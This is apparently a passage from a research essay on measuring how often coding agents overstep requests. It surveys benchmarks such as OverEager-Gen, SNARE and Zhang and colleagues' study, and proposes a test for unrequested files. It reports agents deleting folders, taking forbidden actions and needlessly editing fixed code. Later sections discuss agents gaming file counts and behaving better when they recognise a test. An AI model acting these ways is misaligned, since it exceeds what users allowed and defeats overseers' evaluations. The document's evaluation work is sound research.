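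Writing an unauthorised SUMMARY.md is overeager by this definition, because it changes the folder. But the benchmark flags a run only if the agent sets off a "trap", a rule the designers wrote in advance for that scenario, such as "the file .env.old no longer exists". It would miss a stray summary unless the designers had written a trap for it.

Qu and colleagues also wanted each scenario to separate careful agents from careless ones. They wrote three scripted ways of playing a scenario (cautious, moderate and overeager) and compared the sets of traps, $T$, that each one set off. They accepted a scenario only if

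$$T_{\text{cautious}} \subseteq T_{\text{moderate}} \subseteq T_{\text{overeager}} \quad\text{and}\quad T_{\text{cautious}} \neq T_{\text{overeager}}$$

In one scenario, the task is to clean up an unfamiliar folder. The cautious script deletes only temporary and cache files and sets off no traps. The moderate one also deletes an old database script, which sets off one trap. The overeager one deletes two whole folders, which sets off two traps.

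This check is sensible, but it removed only five of 505 candidate scenarios, all duplicates. A scenario that distinguishes between three scripts may also fail to distinguish between real agents, and in several of the benchmark's 24 categories no agent set off a trap.

### What happens when the prompt states the limits

Test designers can make verdicts clearer by telling the agent exactly what it may touch. In OverEager-Gen, Qu and colleagues tested how this affects the agent's behavior. They wrote 76 scenarios in two versions, identical except that only one included a "Scope of consent" section. The table shows how often Claude Code overstepped with three different models.

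| Model in Claude Code | Scope stated | Statement removed |
|---|---|---|
| GLM-4.6 | 0.0% | 17.1% |
| MiniMax-M2.7 | 3.9% | 21.1% |
| Sonnet 4.6 | 3.9% | 15.8% |

With GLM-4.6, Claude Code looked perfectly restrained until the researchers removed the statement of its limits. A test that spells out the limits may measure whether an agent reads and obeys them, rather than whether it can judge what a request covers. The invoicing developer said nothing about files, so an agent working for her has to judge what her request covers.

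The size of the effect is much less certain than its direction. In another set of runs, MiniMax-M2.7 overstepped in 6.6% of the scenarios without the statement, instead of 21.1%. Across the full 500 scenarios, which also vary in wording, number of files and distractions, GLM-4.6 overstepped only 2.6 percentage points more often when the prompt had no statement about scope than when it included explicit limits. That gap could be due to chance. Still, running both versions and reporting them separately takes little effort.

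### The harness can change the ranking

Sonnet 4.6 overstepped in 27.7% of OverEager-Gen runs in Claude Code and 1.1% in OpenHands. OpenHands completed slightly more of the tasks than the other harnesses did, so it didn't get its low rates by doing less. Qu and colleagues think its rates are low because it asks before continuing, while the others let the agent proceed.

Their next benchmark gave nearly the opposite result, with OpenHands now having the highest rates of overstepping. *SNARE* (Qu, Liu and colleagues, 2026) ran the same four harnesses with five models, 500 times for each combination. Agents overstepped in 19.51% of the 10,000 runs. Of the variation between combinations that the researchers' statistical model explained, 56% was due to the harness, 21% to the AI model, and the rest to the particular pairing of the two.

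| Harness, with Sonnet 4.6 | OverEager-Gen | SNARE |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Code | 27.7% | 19.6% |
| Codex CLI | 5.4% | 11.2% |
| Gemini CLI | 10.4% | 11.0% |
| OpenHands | 1.1% | 42.8% |

SNARE differs in two ways that probably matter. First, besides traps, it flags any run that adds or removes a file, even one the user would have accepted. Read literally, this rule penalises an agent for creating a file that the user requested. The rule may account for most of the flagged runs, because traps alone fired in only about 2% to 7% of runs on average in the combinations with enough logged data. So SNARE detects surplus files to some extent, and OpenHands may leave more of them. The published rates don't separate additions from deletions, or wanted files from unwanted ones.

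The other difference is that SNARE deliberately tries to provoke overstepping. It allocates more runs to the types of scenario in which the agent has already overstepped, while still covering all 24 categories. It also adds one or two nudges to each scenario, such as an urgent deadline or a bait file. One nudge appends a sentence like "Feel free to clean up anything else", which arguably authorises the extra work. In the SNARE paper, Qu and colleagues say that 19.51% is the rate at which they can provoke overstepping, and that the rate in ordinary use would be lower.

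### A broader benchmark with a similar rate

In *Act on Your Behalf, Beyond Your Authorization*, Zhang, Li and colleagues (2026) report almost the same figure, 19.2%, for a rather different measure. They collected 44 real cases of agents exceeding their instructions and expanded them into 286 tasks, 32 of which involve software. For each task, they specified the instruction, what counts as completing it, and which actions are out of bounds. They tested four models at two effort settings in three harnesses, for a total of 6,864 runs. An AI judge decided separately whether the agent had finished the task and whether it had overstepped.

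Task completion and overstepping were unrelated across combinations of model, harness and effort, and 19.1% of completed runs included a forbidden action. More reasoning effort did not change the overall rate of overstepping (19.3% at low effort, 19.1% at high). Agents overstepped about as often when the action did no direct harm (20.8%) as when it did (17.9%), and the difference could be chance. This is the most relevant result for unrequested files, because a benchmark that measures only damage would miss the harmless cases.

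In tests by Zhang and colleagues, the harness made little difference on average, with models overstepping in 18.1% to 19.7% of runs. It did matter for one model, GPT-5.6 Sol, which overstepped in about 14% of runs in two harnesses and 18.9% in the third. Every harness had the same tools for the tasks, which may explain why the averages were so close.

OverEager-Gen and SNARE build their scenarios mostly around deletion, credentials and configuration. Zhang and colleagues' tasks range from office email to healthcare, and their judge checks only for the actions on each task's list. None of these rates measures how often agents leave unrequested files.

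### When the right change is no change

*Coding Agents Don't Know When to Act* (Gloaguen, Mündler and colleagues, 2026) came closer to testing restraint in both directions. The researchers took 200 issues from SWE-bench Verified, applied the official fix, and then gave agents the original bug report. The correct response was to leave the program alone, but agents edited it in 35% to 65% of cases.

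GPT-5.4 mini left the fixed code alone in 60.5% of cases. That rose to 88.5% when the prompt told it to reproduce the bug first and, if the bug was gone, to report that and change nothing. Telling it only to reproduce the bug lowered the rate to 47.5%, so the improvement came from permission to leave the code alone.

The researchers then tried the same prompt on 150 issues to which they had applied a wrong fix. The code still needed work, but GPT-5.4 mini left it alone in 93.6% of cases, up from 77.3% with the plain bug report. Testing only the issues that were already fixed would have made the prompt look like a clear improvement.

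Gloaguen and colleagues ignore changes to tests, comments and documentation, so their scores don't cover most of the files users complain about. A plain count of new files might even reverse their result for Sonnet 4.6, because 69.2% of the runs that rightly left the code alone added a test, compared with 41.4% of those that edited it needlessly. The researchers suspect that the agents that left the code alone directed their tendency to act into checking instead.

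### A test for files

A test of restraint with files needs some tasks where an extra file is unwanted and others where the project implies one. The cleanest way to get both is to create them in pairs. For example, some projects keep a folder with a short release note for every bug fix. Suppose an invoicing program exists in two versions, one with such a folder and a history of notes, and one without. The bug, the code and the request are identical, and the request doesn't mention files. A good agent adds a release note in the first version and no extra file in the second. An agent can do well on both only by looking at how the project works.

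Scripts can check each pair before it is used to test agents, much as in OverEager-Gen. One script makes the fix and adds nothing, another adds only the release note, and a third adds the release note and SUMMARY.md. The scoring should rank the first script highest on one version and the second script highest on the other. If it doesn't, the pair needs repair.

The next step is to compare the folder before and after each run. Each snapshot should record every file's name and a fingerprint of its contents, including files that version control ignores and files anywhere outside the project that the agent can write to. Do and colleagues leave out caches and temporary files that the agent removed, which makes sense here too. Running the project's tests once without an agent shows which files the tests create, and starting the harness with a trivial request shows which ones the harness creates.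 Keeping a full copy of the final folder, as Qu and colleagues do, lets researchers change the scoring later without paying for new runs.

People who know the project should then label each new file, using the four questions that define an unrequested artifact. They should decide what each task calls for before they see any agent's work, because a well-written file can seem necessary once it exists. At least two people should label each file separately, without knowing which agent wrote it or what any automatic check concluded. Qu and colleagues' annotators could see the verdicts of the automatic rules as they worked, which probably raised the agreement between them and the rules. The rules flagged 25 of 50 sampled runs, and the annotators confirmed 19 of those and found none that the rules had missed.

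The test also needs a user who can answer the agent's questions. An agent that asks "Do you want a summary file?" has shown restraint, but without a reply it would be penalised or get stuck. Zhang and colleagues used a simulated user who replies only when the agent makes contact and never volunteers the limits. Agents that asked something before finishing overstepped less often (14.0% compared with 21.6%), though this doesn't show that asking was the reason. In 68.4% of the overstepping runs that included a question, the agent asked only after it had overstepped. A fair test for unrequested files scores the final folder and reports the number of questions alongside that score, since a user may find constant questions worse than a stray file.

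### Repeats and harnesses

A single run is weak evidence of whether a user can rely on an agent. *τ-bench* (Yao, Shinn and colleagues, 2024), a test of customer-service agents, introduced pass^k to measure reliability. It is the chance that an agent succeeds in all of $k$ attempts at the same task. GPT-4o, a leading model at the time, solved fewer than half the tasks on a single attempt, and its pass^8 on the retail tasks was below 25%.

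Zhang and colleagues repeated 30 of their tasks three times in every combination of model, effort and harness. Agents completed the task without overstepping in 75.7% of single runs, and in all three runs in 63.6% of cases. If every run had the same independent chance of success, all three would succeed only about 43% of the time, so agents tend to behave consistently on a given task. Repeats are useful, but a fixed budget gives a better estimate of the overall rate when spent on new tasks than on many repeats of old ones.

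The conflicting harness results are a reason to test every model in at least two harnesses and to publish the results for each combination instead of an average. With 100 tasks of each kind, three repeats and two harnesses, this would take 1,200 runs per model, well within the scale of existing benchmarks. Further runs could isolate the effect of standing instructions by changing only one line about files in the system prompt.

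### A worked example

Suppose two agents each do 100 tasks where an extra file is unwanted and 100 where the project implies that one is wanted. Agent A writes a file in 40 of the unwanted cases and 95 of the wanted ones. Agent B writes one in 5 of the unwanted cases and 55 of the wanted ones. For simplicity, assume that every file written in a wanted case is the right one.

| | Agent A | Agent B |
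|---|---|---|
| Unwanted files, out of 100 | 40 | 5 |
| Missing files, out of 100 | 5 | 45 |
| Correct when a file is unwanted | 60% | 95% |
| Correct when a file is wanted | 95% | 55% |
| Balanced accuracy | 77.5% | 75% |

B looks eight times better than A on unwanted files alone, but A scores slightly higher on balanced accuracy, the average of the two percentages above it. An agent that always writes a file and one that never does would both score 50%.

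A's lead of 2.5 points is too small to mean much. With 100 tasks of each kind, the standard error of the difference is about 3.8 points if the two agents' results are independent. Reliably detecting a real difference of 2.5 points would take roughly 1,800 tasks of each kind. The difference in unwanted files, however, is far too large to be chance, so a report should give both error rates and not just the average.

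Balanced accuracy also treats the two mistakes as equally bad. If an extra file costs the user $e$ and a missing one costs $m$, the total costs are

$$\text{A: } 40e + 5m \qquad\qquad \text{B: } 5e + 45m$$

A causes less trouble overall when $35e < 40m$, meaning an extra file causes less than 8/7 as much trouble as a missing one. Someone who needs 20 minutes to write a missing test and two minutes to delete a stray summary should prefer A, but B may well suit someone whose colleagues might take an unchecked summary as authoritative.

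Real work won't be split evenly between the two kinds of task. If a share $q$ of a user's requests call for a file, A is cheaper when

$$\frac{e}{m} < \frac{8}{7}\cdot\frac{q}{1-q}$$

When $q$ is 10%, A is the better choice only if an extra file is less than about an eighth as bad as a missing one. The user with the 20-minute test would still choose A, but only by a small margin. This is another reason to publish the two rates separately, because each team can then weight them by how bad each error is for it and by its own mix of work.

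### Rewarding an agent that does nothing

An agent that does nothing gets a perfect score on tasks where a file is unwanted. τ-bench has had the same problem, because the right outcome of some of its tasks is an unchanged database. *Establishing Best Practices for Building Rigorous Agentic Benchmarks* (2025) reports that an agent which stops immediately passes 38% of the airline tasks and 6% of the retail ones.

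The simplest way to avoid rewarding an idle agent is to count a run as correct only if the requested fix works and the files are right. An agent that does nothing then scores zero instead of 50%. Researchers should still publish the breakdown, as Zhang and colleagues do. In their runs, agents finished the task within bounds 74.6% of the time, finished but overstepped 17.6% of the time, failed within bounds 6.3% of the time, and failed and overstepped 1.5% of the time.

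Comparing file counts only among successful runs introduces a different bias. An agent that solves more of the hard tasks has more chances to leave scripts behind on them, so the comparison should include only tasks that both agents solved.

### Text that moves somewhere else

An agent can lower its file count by putting the same text in the README, in code comments or in its final message. Qu and colleagues acknowledge a related limitation of OverEager-Gen, which can miss forbidden actions in places it doesn't monitor, such as a remote service.

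A file test should count the words an agent adds in each place, including chat messages, code comments, commit messages and pull request descriptions. If the agent moves a report from SUMMARY.md to a short chat message, that should count as an improvement, because many users asked for it. If it moves the report into code comments instead, the text stays in the project and is harder to remove.

### Disagreement over what is implied

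People who know a project can still disagree about what a request covers. In one of Zhang and colleagues' tasks, a performer asks an agent to send show dates to a booking agent. The agent sent the dates along with the venue, city, ticket tier and a short memo. Although both had full information about what was sent, a human annotator thought the additions went beyond the request, while the AI judge classed them as useful context.

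Such disagreements can affect a score more than the agents' behaviour does. Suppose the labellers in the worked example change their minds about 10 of the 100 unwanted cases and decide that the project did imply a file. If A wrote the file in all 10 and B in none, A's balanced accuracy rises to 81.1% and B's falls to 72.2%. A's lead grows from 2.5 points to almost 9, though neither agent did anything differently. Researchers should leave disputed tasks out of the main score and show how the result changes under each reading. If labellers often disagree about a project, the agent probably should have asked whether the user wanted a file.

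### Agents that recognise the test

An agent that realises it is being tested may behave better than it would in real use. Højmark and colleagues saw models occasionally recognise a statement about grading as a sign of a test, but none of the benchmarks described here reports how often its agents recognised they were being tested. SNARE limits each scenario to two nudges because of a similar concern that more would make the prompt look obviously adversarial.

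A test for unrequested files can be hard to recognize as a test because it needs no bait. It can use ordinary bug reports in ordinary projects, provided the folder isn't suspiciously small and the request doesn't dwell on files. Pairing tasks that call for a file with tasks that don't also gives some protection, since an agent that suspects a test and stops writing files will score worse on the tasks that call for one. However, an agent that responds by studying the project's customs more carefully than usual will score better on both kinds.

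Researchers can search the logs for places where the agent mentions being tested, and report the results with and without those runs. This search will miss an agent that recognises the test without mentioning it. Researchers can also check which new files users delete before committing in real projects, to see whether agents that do well in the test also leave fewer unwanted files in ordinary use.
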